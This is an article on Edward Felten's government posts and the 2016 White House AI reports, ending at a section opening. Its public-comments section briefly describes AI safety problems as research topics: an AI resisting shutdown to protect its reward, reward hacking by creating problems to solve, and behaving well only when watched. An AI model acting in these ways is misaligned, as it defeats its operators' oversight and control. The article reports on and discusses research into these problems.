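# Edward Felten's government service and the 2016 White House AI reports

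## Felten's posts at the Federal Trade Commission and the White House

Edward Felten, an American computer scientist and longtime Princeton professor, has held several posts in the US government. In October 2016, a federal committee he co-chaired produced a White House report on artificial intelligence. The committee considered the fear that machines might one day become far more intelligent than people and escape human control, and advised that this fear should have little effect on current policy.

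That advice rested on a distinction between Narrow AI and General AI. Narrow AI was the committee's term for systems that each do one kind of task, such as translating text or playing the board game Go. All AI in use in 2016 was of this kind. General AI meant a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The fears about superintelligence concerned General AI and whatever might come after it.

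Three federal bodies contributed to the 2016 reports. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where Felten worked from 2015 to 2017, advises the president. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In May 2016 it set up the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the AI subcommittee), which Felten co-chaired. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates computing research across agencies. The AI subcommittee's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the policy report), came out on 12 October 2016. A NITRD task force wrote *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (the research plan), which came out the same day.

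### The first Chief Technologist

Felten's first full-time government job was at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against fraudulent, deceptive and unfair business practices and enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He had been a part-time consultant there since August 2010, and that November the chairman, Jon Leibowitz, named him the agency's first Chief Technologist. He took a one-year leave from Princeton and, as Princeton Alumni Weekly reported, began in January 2011. He stayed about twenty months, until the computer scientist Steven Bellovin succeeded him in September 2012.

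In the FTC announcement, Leibowitz said that Felten would bring expertise on high-technology markets and computer security. He also expected Felten to help with online privacy recommendations already under way and with enforcement actions that the agency was about to bring.

An agency of lawyers and economists had good reason to want someone with Felten's technical skills. Much of its privacy work consists of checking whether companies do what they promised their customers. If a company promises that its app shares no identifying data, someone has to examine what the app sends and determine whether it could identify anybody. Antitrust cases raise similar technical questions. When Microsoft argued in its antitrust case that its browser could not be separated from its operating system, Felten showed that it could. Scientific American's *From gadfly to bureaucrat*, published when he got the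 job, described that work and how he narrowly escaped a lawsuit for publishing flaws he had found in the recording industry's music-encryption technology.

As the FTC's chief technologist, Felten had no vote on whether to bring a case, issue a rule or accept a settlement. The commissioners, five of them at full strength, made those decisions. He could tell them that a company's technical claim was false, and could explain a technology to the staff or the public. According to Princeton University's *FTC appoints Princeton computer scientist Felten as chief technologist*, his brief covered online privacy and cybersecurity for consumers, as well as mergers and anticompetitive behaviour in the technology industry. Felten said he took the post to apply what he had been studying and "see the policy-making process from the inside."

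### Do Not Track

While at the FTC, Felten worked on the long, unsuccessful negotiations over a Do Not Track standard at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where companies, researchers and public-interest groups settle the technical rules of the web.

The problem was tracking by companies whose sites the reader never chose to visit. A page on a news site usually contains material from other companies, such as an advertisement or a script that counts visitors. The reader's browser requests each piece from the supplying company's server and sends along any cookie, a small identifying file, that the company stored in the browser earlier. An advertising network with material on ten thousand sites can therefore recognise the same browser on all of them and compile a history of what its owner reads.

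Do Not Track was a browser setting that added the line "DNT: 1" to every such request. A value of 0 meant that the user agreed to tracking, and the absence of the line meant that the user had expressed no preference. The setting did not block anything, so the browser still sent the cookie, and the company receiving the request was free to ignore the line.

The name Do Not Track echoed the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of telephone numbers that most telemarketers may not call. Felten had earlier advised the FTC on a proposed equivalent for email, which the agency declined to build in 2004, partly because spammers could use a registry of email addresses as a mailing list. Do Not Track needed no list because each browser sent its user's preference with its web requests. But Do Not Call had the force of law, and no federal statute required anyone to honour a Do Not Track signal. The FTC's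 staff had endorsed the idea in December 2010, a month before Felten started full time, but the agency had no power to impose it. It could, however, pursue a company that promised to honour the signal and then broke its word. Enforcement required an agreed definition of that promise, and the W3C opened a working group in September 2011 to supply one.

Its members agreed fairly easily on the format of the signal, but not on what a company had to do on receiving it. Privacy advocates wanted the company to stop collecting the user's browsing history, with narrow exceptions. Advertising companies saw this as a threat to much of their business. They were more willing to stop using the history to choose advertisements while still collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences, but that would have surprised a user who had ticked a box marked "do not track".

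Things got worse in 2012, when Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would turn the signal on by default. Advertisers had been prepared to consider a signal that a minority of users would choose deliberately. They replied that a signal Microsoft had switched on did not show what the user wanted, and that they would not honour it. They had some grounds for this, because the draft standard required the signal to reflect a user's choice, although a default of "off" does not reflect a choice either.

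The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main self-regulatory group, walked out in September 2013. MediaPost's *White House Taps Privacy Expert Ed Felten For Key Role* described the effort as "still underway" when Felten moved to the White House in 2015. In January 2019 the W3C closed the working group because too few companies had adopted the signal, and published its work as a note instead of a standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because an unusual setting makes a browser slightly easier to single out and track.

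Felten had left the FTC a year before the advertisers walked out, and the outcome is weak evidence about the quality of his advice, because the scheme depended on the consent of companies that earned money from the practice it was meant to stop. Making the signal simple and precise could not give those companies a reason to obey it.

### Does hashing make data anonymous?

In April 2012, Felten examined a common privacy claim in *Does Hashing Make Data “Anonymous”?*, a post on the FTC's technology blog. Companies that held sensitive identifiers often "hashed" them and then described the result as anonymous. Felten answered that it usually was not, and he showed why with the nine-digit Social Security number, which identifies Americans to their government, employers and banks.

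A hash function is a mathematical procedure that turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, but the outputs have no other discernible pattern, and changing one digit of the input makes the output look entirely different. Felten used a hash function called SHA-1, whose output is 160 bits long and usually written as forty characters. The claim of anonymity sounds plausible because nobody knows a practical way to work out the original number from the string.

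An analyst can recover a Social Security number from its hash by trying every possible number, without reversing the hash function. A Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most 10⁹, or one billion, of them. The analyst starts at 000-00-0000, hashes it, compares the result with the original hash, and moves on to the next number until the two match. At ten million hashes a second, a modest rate, a computer gets through the entire list in 10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds and finds the match after 50 seconds on average. Felten estimated that a laptop would finish in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee.

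He added that a clever analyst would compute the hashes once, in advance, and keep an index. A SHA-1 hash takes up 20 bytes and a nine-digit number fits into 4, so a table pairing every nine-digit number with its hash needs about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the table is sorted by hash, a computer can find any entry in about 30 comparisons, because each comparison halves the remaining entries and 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

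The anonymity claim is mistaken because an analyst can search the function's possible inputs, of which there are only a billion. The claim relies on the number of possible outputs, 2¹⁶⁰, a 49-digit number too large for anyone to search through. The same search works for any field whose possible values a computer can list, such as telephone numbers. Extra knowledge about the person shortens the list further.

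Readers of the FTC blog asked Felten about the obvious fix, adding a "salt" (a random string) to each number before hashing it. He first replied that this would work if the salt was random and secret. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, objected that a salt in the usual sense is stored in readable form next to the hash. It makes the ready-made index useless, but an analyst who can read the salt can still try all billion numbers against one person's record. Felten conceded the point and clarified that the data is protected by a properly generated secret that is hashed together with the number and then kept secret. If that secret is 128 bits long, the analyst has 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try for the secret alone, which would take around 10²² years at a billion a second.

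Peter Swire, a law professor who became co-chair of the Do Not Track working group later that year, raised a more practical case. He argued that many employees may see a company's records, and that hashing protects customers from them if they see only the hashes and do not know the secret. Felten agreed that the case mattered but thought hashing was the wrong remedy. He argued that an employee who should not see the number should not see its hash either, since the hash conveys nothing useful.

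A hash can do harm even if nobody reverses it. The same input always gives the same output, so anyone who finds the same hashed identifier in two records knows that both belong to one person. In a companion post, Felten also warned that someone could follow an online pseudonym over time and gather enough detail to identify its owner, according to IAPP's *Felten* (2012), a digest from an association of privacy professionals.

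The FTC later brought cases along these lines. In 2015 it acted against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through stores by the hardware addresses of their phones. Nomi hashed the addresses before storing them, but the FTC objected in its complaint that the result was still a persistent unique identifier. In another case, the agency alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and so had revealed who was seeking counselling. Nothing shows that Felten's post caused either case, but in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), FTC staff cited it by name as a warning that such companies had failed to heed. Their one correction was that the search, which once took minutes, now takes seconds on faster computers.

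### The White House, and a later post

In May 2015 Felten joined OSTP as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer. Megan Smith, the Chief Technology Officer, and Alexander Macgillivray, another deputy, announced the appointment. They said the job of the technologists then arriving at the White House was both to make sure policy decisions drew on a sound understanding of current technology and to improve the government's services and its dealings with the public.

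MediaPost described him as a privacy and copyright expert, and he had already published views on both when he arrived. In 2014, after Facebook had altered some users' news feeds to see whether moods were contagious, most critics asked whether the company should have obtained consent. Felten argued that manipulating what people see also affects their privacy, and that anyone judging the ethics of such an experiment should consider that effect. He had also long criticised the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to break digital locks on software. Researchers often have to break these locks to study what is behind them, so he thought the law deterred legitimate research as well as copying.

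OSTP, like the chief technologist's office at the FTC, gives advice. It does not issue regulations or sue companies, but it can bring agencies together through the NSTC. A deputy chief technology officer could use that ability to get officials from across the government to work on one subject, which in 2016 was AI.

Felten later became a part-time member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how the government's counterterrorism work affects privacy and civil liberties. President Trump nominated him in 2018. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed him and a colleague, Travis LeBlanc, and both sued. A district judge found the dismissals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The appeal was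 then put on hold pending *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the FTC, where Felten had worked. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will but did not rule on other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The D.C. Circuit heard argument in the privacy board case in November 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December. Even a victory would probably not return Felten to his seat, because his term ended in January 2025 and the extra year the law allowed him to serve ran out in January 2026.

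## How the 2016 reports were made and what they recommended

Felten opened the White House's public work on AI with a blog post on 3 May 2016, which Robohub reprinted in *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He announced four public workshops, a report later that year, and a new AI subcommittee, which would first meet the following week. He hoped the workshops would "spur public dialogue". He also wanted agencies to try AI in parts of government that had not traditionally focused on technology, such as social welfare and criminal justice. The risks he listed were lost jobs, safety, and the difficulty of predicting and controlling complex systems. He did not mention superintelligence, and he wrote that existing AI was nothing like the "general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit".

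The NSTC chartered the subcommittee three days later, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by Felten's co-chair, Michael Garris. Garris was a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, served as executive secretary. The subcommittee's members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven White House offices. The subcommittee was to advise the administration on AI, coordinate federal research and agencies' use of the technology, and track progress in the field. Its charter ran until the end of July 2017, six months into the next presidency.

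### The workshops

OSTP held five workshops in just over six weeks, according to the National Science and Technology Council's policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

| Date | City | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
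| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

Some documents count only four workshops. Felten had promised four, and IAPP's *White House to commence artificial intelligence workshops* named the cities as Seattle, Washington, Pittsburgh and New York. The Tech Policy Lab, the University of Washington centre that co-hosted the Seattle meeting, described it as the first of four in *Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The missing workshop is the one in Palo Alto, held at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) probably added it after the first announcement, or did not at first count a session at a larger event as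 part of the series. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which appeared four days after the Palo Alto meeting, still referred to four workshops. By September, Felten and Lyons (2016) counted five.

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. In Seattle, Felten and his colleagues sat on panels with law professors and AI researchers. Speakers in Washington described software that recognises individual whales in tourists' photographs to track their migrations. In Pittsburgh, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to rule out bad outcomes by inspection. He said developers should write a long list of the bad outcomes they could think of and build a test for each. The New York organisers limited their workshop to the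 next five to ten years. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, said there that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

### What the public responses said about long-term risk

The request for information gave the public until 22 July, less than four weeks, to comment on any of eleven topics in no more than 2,000 words. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) received 161 responses and published them on 6 September. The collected responses, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), include a submission from X, the research lab owned by Google's parent company, twice and three comments in a row from one man, so slightly fewer than 161 people and organisations wrote in. Some responses were a single line long. One respondent wrote that he welcomed his new artificial overlords, and a truck driver warned that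 AI would take his job.

One of the eleven topics was safety and control, and several respondents used it to write about long-term risk. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to bring the subject to public attention, asked the government to fund technical research on it. He proposed four topics that he called "shovel ready", meaning that researchers could start at once:

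- Scalable oversight. People cannot check everything an AI system does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. Researchers would look for ways to make it behave as if someone were watching closely even when feedback is rare or stops.
- Interruptibility. A system that maximises its future reward has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because it would then earn less. The aim is to remove that incentive, so that operators can always halt the system in an emergency.
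- Reward hacking. A system may satisfy its objective literally while defeating the purpose, for example by causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them.
- Value learning. Programmers find it hard to write down exactly what people want. A system might instead infer it from how people behave, but people are not perfectly rational, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide.

Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term risk, was more concerned with how researchers think. Computer security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems, because they expect an intelligent adversary to look for loopholes. Critch believed machine learning researchers too rarely thought this way. They had made rapid progress by building things and seeing what happened, and he argued that nobody should develop a superintelligent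 machine that way. He wanted work to begin on a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone ran it, even as a test. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, made a milder case, writing that value alignment would be important "over the very long term" and that public money could help researchers address it early.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, told OSTP that most of them doubted the prospect of superintelligence, though it cited no survey. It blamed the public's fears on recent successes at narrow tasks, such as playing Go, which had led people to think that AI systems had general intelligence. But AAAI also called research on making AI safer "urgently needed" and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some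 settings, so that people could still oversee them.

In *Public Interest Comment*, written for the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group, Hagemann (2016) urged officials not to talk about doomsday scenarios at all. He quoted Felten's blog post to show that the White House already had a sense of proportion. He argued that officials should not present runaway AI as a known risk because nobody could quantify the danger. That is a fair point about wording but a poor reason for the "dismissive skepticism" he recommended, because a probability that nobody can calculate is not necessarily small. He was more persuasive when he argued that frightened regulators might delay benefits that were already within reach, such as better medical diagnosis.

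The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, misread the people it was answering when it argued that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in his own submission that researchers worried a system might pursue the goals its programmers gave it "all too well" when those goals differed from what the programmers intended, not that machines would wake up and rebel. None of Bostrom's four problems requires a conscious machine either.

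The two camps still wanted much the same policy. Soares, the Chamber and the Niskanen Center all recommended against broad regulation, and AAAI preferred rules for particular uses to blanket laws. The Chamber, like Bostrom, wanted the government to support basic research into safety. In the policy report, the subcommittee described a "general consensus" among respondents that broad regulation of AI would be unwise at that time. The respondents were not a random sample, and many had a commercial interest in the outcome. But MIRI did not, and its agreement makes the consensus harder to dismiss as industry lobbying. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects many of the passages on long-term risk, from both sides.

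### Who wrote the two reports

The subcommittee drafted the policy report between May and September, with help from staff at OSTP and other agencies. Its charter also called for a strategic plan for AI research. On 15 June the subcommittee passed that task to NITRD, which set up a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Garris, the subcommittee's other co-chair, also sat on the task force. Felten did not, so his formal connection to the research plan was as co-chair of the subcommittee that commissioned it.

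The NSTC's Committee on Technology, the subcommittee's parent body, reviewed the policy report and agreed with it. The report presents its assessment of superintelligence as the parent committee's. John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the Chief Technology Officer, signed the covering letter. Felten and Lyons announced the report in a blog post, *The Administration's Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It came out on 12 October, the day before President Obama was due to discuss AI at a White House conference, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

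### The 23 recommendations

Four of the policy report's 23 recommendations concern safety engineering and monitoring AI progress. Most of the others deal with AI that already existed.

The first group of recommendations encouraged public uses of AI. The subcommittee asked agencies to release more data for training AI systems, to share what they learned about using them, and to build up departments that did little research. The Department of Labor had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health, even though it had an obvious use for AI in retraining workers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had sponsored a "digital tutor" that trained Navy recruits to run computer systems. Its graduates often outperformed experts with seven to ten years of experience. Early evidence suggested that the tutor could also raise civilian workers'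 incomes, but the subcommittee wanted independent randomised trials to confirm this.

The subcommittee advised agencies that regulated products containing AI, such as cars and aircraft, to check first whether existing rules dealt with the new risks, and to adapt the rules if they did not. Agencies should consider the risks that AI removed as well as those it added, and look for ways to lower the cost of compliance without making products less safe. Regulators would need to understand the technology to do this, so the subcommittee also asked agencies to bring technical experts into senior discussions.

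Its main example was transport. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration had begun to allow routine commercial flights by small drones, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet and within the operator's sight. It planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation accumulated. Safety was harder to show for self-driving cars, because American roads see only about one death for every 100 million miles driven. If a fleet of driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it would cover *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*n*/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 300 million miles. A company that relied on deaths alone would therefore need about 300 million miles without one to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. X told OSTP that its test cars had driven themselves 1.7 million miles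 in seven years.

The subcommittee recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry to share more data on minor crashes and near misses, which are much more common than deaths and so can reveal problems sooner. Airlines had a system for sharing such data, but carmakers did not. The subcommittee also recommended investment in an automated air traffic system and further gradual changes to the rules for driverless cars and drones.

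The subcommittee argued for research funding on economic grounds. Basic research benefits everyone, but the company that does it bears the whole cost, so companies do too little. The subcommittee cited estimates that total research spending was only a quarter to a half of what would be best for economic growth. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The subcommittee asked for "a steady increase", especially for basic and long-term work, but did not name a figure.

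It was similarly cautious about the workforce, recommending a study of how to increase its size, quality and diversity. Women made up 18% of computer science graduates, down from 37% in 1984, and 13.7% of participants at one of the main AI conferences of 2015.

The subcommittee wanted a government-wide strategy for working with other countries on AI, and closer cooperation with them on research. It also asked agencies to plan for how AI and cybersecurity would affect each other. It asked the government to finish a single policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that complied with the laws of war. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required senior officials to review any weapon that could select and attack targets by itself, once before development and again before use. The subcommittee did not take up a proposal from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had asked in its response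 for an international treaty banning such weapons unless people kept meaningful control over them.

### Bias that nobody intended

The recommendations on fairness responded to evidence that software was already harming people. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that a commercial tool some judges used to predict reoffending appeared to be biased against black defendants. The subcommittee recommended that federal agencies verify the fairness and effectiveness of AI systems before relying on them for important decisions about individuals. It wanted similar evidence for systems that states and cities bought with federal grants. It also urged universities to teach ethics to computer science students, but warned that good intentions were not enough.

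To show why, the subcommittee used an example from Moritz Hardt, a researcher at Google. Some online services require customers to use their real names and train a model to detect false ones. People who invent a name often choose something fanciful, so the model may learn that a first name that occurs only once in the data is probably false. This rule can be useful for the population as a whole, but it works badly for a small ethnic group with distinctive names.

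Suppose the data contain 100,000 people, all using their real names, with 99,000 in the majority and 1,000 in the minority. Each group has its own 1,000 first names, and parents pick one of their group's names at random. Each majority name then belongs to 99 people on average, and practically nobody in the majority has a unique one. Each minority name belongs to one person on average, and the chance that none of the other 999 members shares a given person's name is (1 − 1/1,000)^999, or about 37%. The model would flag about 370 members of the minority as frauds and almost nobody else.

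The model treats the minority differently, although nobody designed it to. The sample already matches the population exactly, so a more representative one would not help. The model is wrong about fewer than 0.4% of the people in the data, so the problem shows up only when someone checks its accuracy for the minority separately.

### The report on jobs, and the criticism

The subcommittee left the effect of AI on employment to a separate White House group and asked for its report by the end of the year. In December the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which predicted that AI would make the country richer but leave some workers worse off. The report called for "aggressive policy action" to help those workers and spread the gains. It recommended investing in AI, educating people for the jobs AI would create, and strengthening support for workers who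 lost their jobs. The October report had warned that automation would affect low-wage jobs most and could widen inequality.

Early reactions to the policy report were mixed. MIRI called it "very promising" and was pleased that the White House was discussing General AI at all. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), published two days after the release, said officials had "punted" most of the bigger questions to future legislators. This criticism has some merit, since four of the recommendations call for another document: the workforce study, the report on jobs, the international strategy and the weapons policy.

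In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2018), Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues compared the policy report with reports from the European Parliament and the British House of Commons. They found that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic issues, but thought the reports lacked an overall political vision of the society that AI should help to build and a long-term strategy for achieving it.

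In the American case, the subcommittee's limits explain part of the gap. Like OSTP, it could only advise and coordinate, and its recommendations had to be acceptable to officials from 27 departments, agencies and White House offices. It was also short of time, because the Obama administration had only 100 days left in office when the policy report came out.

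## Why the policy report gave long-term risk little weight

In a few paragraphs of the policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology explained why fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It believed that General AI was at least decades away and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to build better AI sets off rapid growth far beyond human intelligence. It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and to fund some research on longer-term ones. The committee concluded that superintelligence warranted some attention as a matter of prudence but should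 not be the main driver of AI policy.

The committee described a scenario in which machines exceed human understanding and leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", and it did not treat this danger as absurd.

This mixture pleased people who wanted opposite things. MIRI welcomed the report and singled out its support for research on longer-term capabilities. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was glad that it put the subject aside. He wrote in his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) that the report "wisely ignores" the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion and its aftermath. "Ignores" is too strong, since the committee gave its reasons. Bundy's main regret on this point was that officials had no plan to teach the public the difference between Narrow and General AI, which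 he thought was necessary for a sensible debate about the singularity.

### A forecast that runs to 2036

The committee had a technical reason to expect a long wait for General AI. Each use of Narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, so researchers could not extend a translation or Go program to handle any task, and decades of trying had made little progress. The committee also recalled that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines with broad intelligence comparable to that of humans were "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

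Other evidence in the report gave less support for giving long-term risk little weight. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion on when human-level AI would arrive as 2030, only 14 years away, to centuries away. On page 23, the subcommittee cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

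Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gives even odds that General AI will arrive by 2040 and assumes the chance of success is the same every year until it does. The probability that it has not arrived after *n* years is then 2^(−*n*/24), so the probability that it has arrived by 2036 is 1 − 2^(−20/24), or about 44%. A forecaster who expects most of the progress to come late will give a lower figure, about 38% if the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily. For arrival by 2036 to be "very unlikely", say 5%, the forecaster would have to place nearly all of the 50% in the last four years.

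The survey's definition explains some of the gap. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is an easier target than the committee's General AI, which had to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, but it is close to the covering letter's looser wording. Their median date also varied between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group of experts. A 50% chance by 2050 would still imply about a one-in-three chance by 2036.

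The committee was free to disagree with the respondents, but if their predictions were highly uncertain, as it said, that was a reason to spread the probability over many dates, including early ones. The subcommittee itself cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, a finding that casts as much doubt on "very unlikely" as on "even odds".

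Half of the 20 years have now passed, and the technical reason for expecting a long wait no longer holds, because a single language model can now translate, write software and do mathematics. In late 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The forecast has not yet failed, since it runs to 2036 and the committee's strict definition of General AI excludes any system that does worse than people at even one kind of cognitive task. Still, few people would now argue that General AI is "very unlikely" in the remaining ten years.

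Speaking for himself in *Digital Decision-Making* (2017), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Felten said there was no clear technical path to General AI, so policy should focus on Narrow AI "for at least the next decade". He opposed any attempt to slow the technology substantially and asked Congress to use "the accelerator and the steering wheel" instead of the brakes.

### Felten's case against an intelligence explosion

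The committee wrote in a footnote that an intelligence explosion might not be likely or even possible, and that machine intelligence might keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. Felten made a fuller case for these doubts in January 2018, a year after he left the White House, in four posts on Freedom to Tinker, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

The first post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, begins with an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on how much faster intelligence improves as it grows. If *I* stands for the intelligence of the best machine, there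 are three simple cases:

- *I* improves at a rate proportional to *I*. Growth is exponential, and *I* doubles at regular intervals.
- *I* improves at a rate proportional to *I*². Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *I* becomes infinite on a definite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense.
- *I* improves at a rate proportional to log *I*. After a time *T*, *I* has grown roughly in line with *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, it increases fifteenfold. An exponential that doubled every 10 units of time would double 90 times over the same period.

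Felten ruled out a literal singularity because virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. He also didn't think exponential growth had to be explosive. For example, savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially but take 70 years to double.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that human history was a counterexample. The world's population once grew by about 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and most measures of human output had accelerated in the same way. Christiano agreed that physical limits must eventually end this acceleration, but asked whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity. His argument seems right, because growth can overwhelm the people living through it without becoming infinite.

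Princeton CITP published the second post a day later, and Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) recommended both. In the second post, Felten argued that even exponential growth might be too much to expect. Computing power had risen about ten-billion-fold in fifty years without changing the nature of human existence, because each doubling did less for the things people care about. Similarly, chess programs' hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but their Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, had risen only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, the logarithmic case applies and an intelligence explosion does not occur.

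Felten acknowledged that nobody could be sure whether machine design was like this. As a student of computational complexity, he found it "very plausible", and he concluded that the burden of proof was on people who predicted an explosion. That is a strong reply to Good, who had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it is less useful to a government, which has to act without proof.

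Several readers objected to the chess graph. Elo compares players by the difference between their ratings, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should expect to take 64% of the game points, whatever the two ratings are. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that a scale based on ratios, made by taking the exponential of every rating, would work just as well. It would make identical predictions but turn the graph's straight line into an exponential curve. He defended Elo as the more natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI. A reader, Sami Liedes, answered that games only show who is better than whom, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", though he thought tasks such as image recognition had a natural measure in the error rate.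 The concession weakened his argument because chess was his main example from AI of diminishing returns.

Linear progress can also be fast enough to worry about. Chess computers had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year. At that rate, a program that is level with the best human player today will be 500 Elo points ahead in ten years and can expect to win about 95% of the available points in their games, so people would lose control of the game without any intelligence explosion.

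Felten expected progress in chess to stop soon, since the best programs were within about 100 to 200 rating points of perfect play. He generalised the idea in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, using a model in which a task has right and wrong answers, people make errors at a constant rate, and the AI's error rate falls exponentially. The AI adds nothing until it overtakes people. After that it can only remove the errors people would have made, so most of the benefit comes early. If its error rate halves every year, it delivers half of the possible gain in the first year after overtaking people and seven-eighths within three years. Felten admitted that the model was too simple, since doing one task better may make other tasks easier.

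Felten's readers found the weak point in his argument. One wrote that a sudden step up in ability across most human tasks would itself be a kind of singularity, and that the technology behind the recent advances was proving "surprisingly general". Another asked why limits in bounded problems such as chess should be evidence about intelligence as a whole. Felten had promised posts on how different AI tasks are connected and on why the singularity had not already happened, but the series lists only four posts, none of them on either subject.

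He returned to the topic that February in a lecture at the University of Toronto. He said the evidence for an intelligence explosion was "not very strong" and proposed to speak of a "multiplicity" instead, according to Yau's *Princeton's Prof. Edward Felten gave the 2018 Grafstein Lecture* (2018). By this he meant that many systems would overtake people at different tasks and at different times, over decades. Felten later co-founded Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, software for the Ethereum blockchain. The company released a long interview, *Ed Felten*, that includes a segment of nearly eight minutes on AI.

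Scholars still defend Felten's general position. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argued that the leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis rest on growth assumptions that their proponents have not supported. But the question is no longer purely theoretical. OpenAI wrote in 2026 of "early evidence of AI-driven research acceleration", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that models might soon be able to build more powerful versions of themselves without human help. Neither statement refutes Felten's logarithmic argument, because AI can speed up research even as each further advance becomes harder to find.

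### Would the same policies suit both cases?

The report's argument depends mostly on the claim that the government should do almost the same things whether or not fears about long-term risk are justified. If that is true, officials do not need to know when General AI will arrive or how fast it will improve.

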